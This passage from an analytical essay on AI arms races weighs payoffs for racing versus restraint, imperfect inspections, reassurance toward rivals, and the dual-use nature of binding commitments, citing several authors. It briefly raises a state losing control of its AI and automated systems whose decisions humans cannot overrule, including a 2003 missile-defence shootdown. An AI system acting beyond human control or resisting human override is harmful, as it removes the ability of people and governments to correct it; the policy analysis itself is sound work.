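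Their case depends on states facing a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back than race as long as the other holds back too. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back is then the better choice if the other state has more than a one-in-nine chance of doing the same. Even quite imperfect inspections could provide that much confidence.

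The conclusion depends on the payoff for racing alone. If it were 12 instead of 2, a state would do better to race whatever the other state did. Katzke and Futerman think the payoff is low because a race could start a war, the winner might lose control of its AI, and whoever controlled the AI could end democracy at home. These are good reasons not to start racing, but a hegemon that had already survived those dangers would have much less reason to hold back, and inspections would only reveal its breach. Their proposal is meant to prevent a decisive lead and does little to bind a state that already has one.

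Patell and Guest accept that complete reassurance is probably impossible if a rival is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and that the country wants to use it. They argue that real rivals will be much less certain. A rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that an American government would abuse it. It may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the restraint has to last only until then.

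This uncertainty makes modest measures more valuable. In the earlier example, the rival attacks if it puts the chance of domination above 20 per cent. Suppose it sees a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then obtain one, and an 80 per cent chance that the United States would use it to dominate. The combined chance is 24 per cent, so the rival attacks. Imperfect safeguards that lowered the last figure from 80 to 60 per cent would reduce the combined chance to 18 per cent and prevent the war. If the rival were certain of the first two points, the safeguards would have to lower the last figure to 20 per cent.

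Partial reassurance can thus help the United States avoid being attacked, which is what it wants. It does less for the rival, which still faces an 18 per cent chance of domination and has given up its best opportunity to prevent it. The safeguards may persuade the rival to wait but be too weak to restrain the United States afterwards.

### Binding threats

Better ways to make promises credible would also make threats credible. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) calls the ability to commit "dual-use" for this reason. A criminal who locks a victim's files can demand more money if the victim is sure that payment will restore the files. A hegemon that could irrevocably programme its weapons to attack any country that refused a demand could extract concessions that no country would make if it thought the hegemon was bluffing.

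Automatic commitments can also go wrong when their sensors make errors. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure a nuclear launch even if an attack killed its leaders. In 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft in the Iraq War, killing both crew members. Its operators had a minute to overrule it, but they trusted the system.

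A commitment is most believable when no human can stop it from being carried out, so governments that want to be believed have a reason to give AI systems the final decision. In November 2026 Trump and Xi agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions by AI, but neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). If humans keep that control, accidents like the one in 2003 may be easier to prevent, but the same humans could overrule a device meant to hold their government to its promise.

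The ability to commit can be a disadvantage even to a state that makes no threats. Patell and Guest warn that adversaries might exploit this ability to coerce the United States into promises it should not make. A blackmailer who wants permanent concessions has more to gain from coercing a government that can bind itself than one that cannot.
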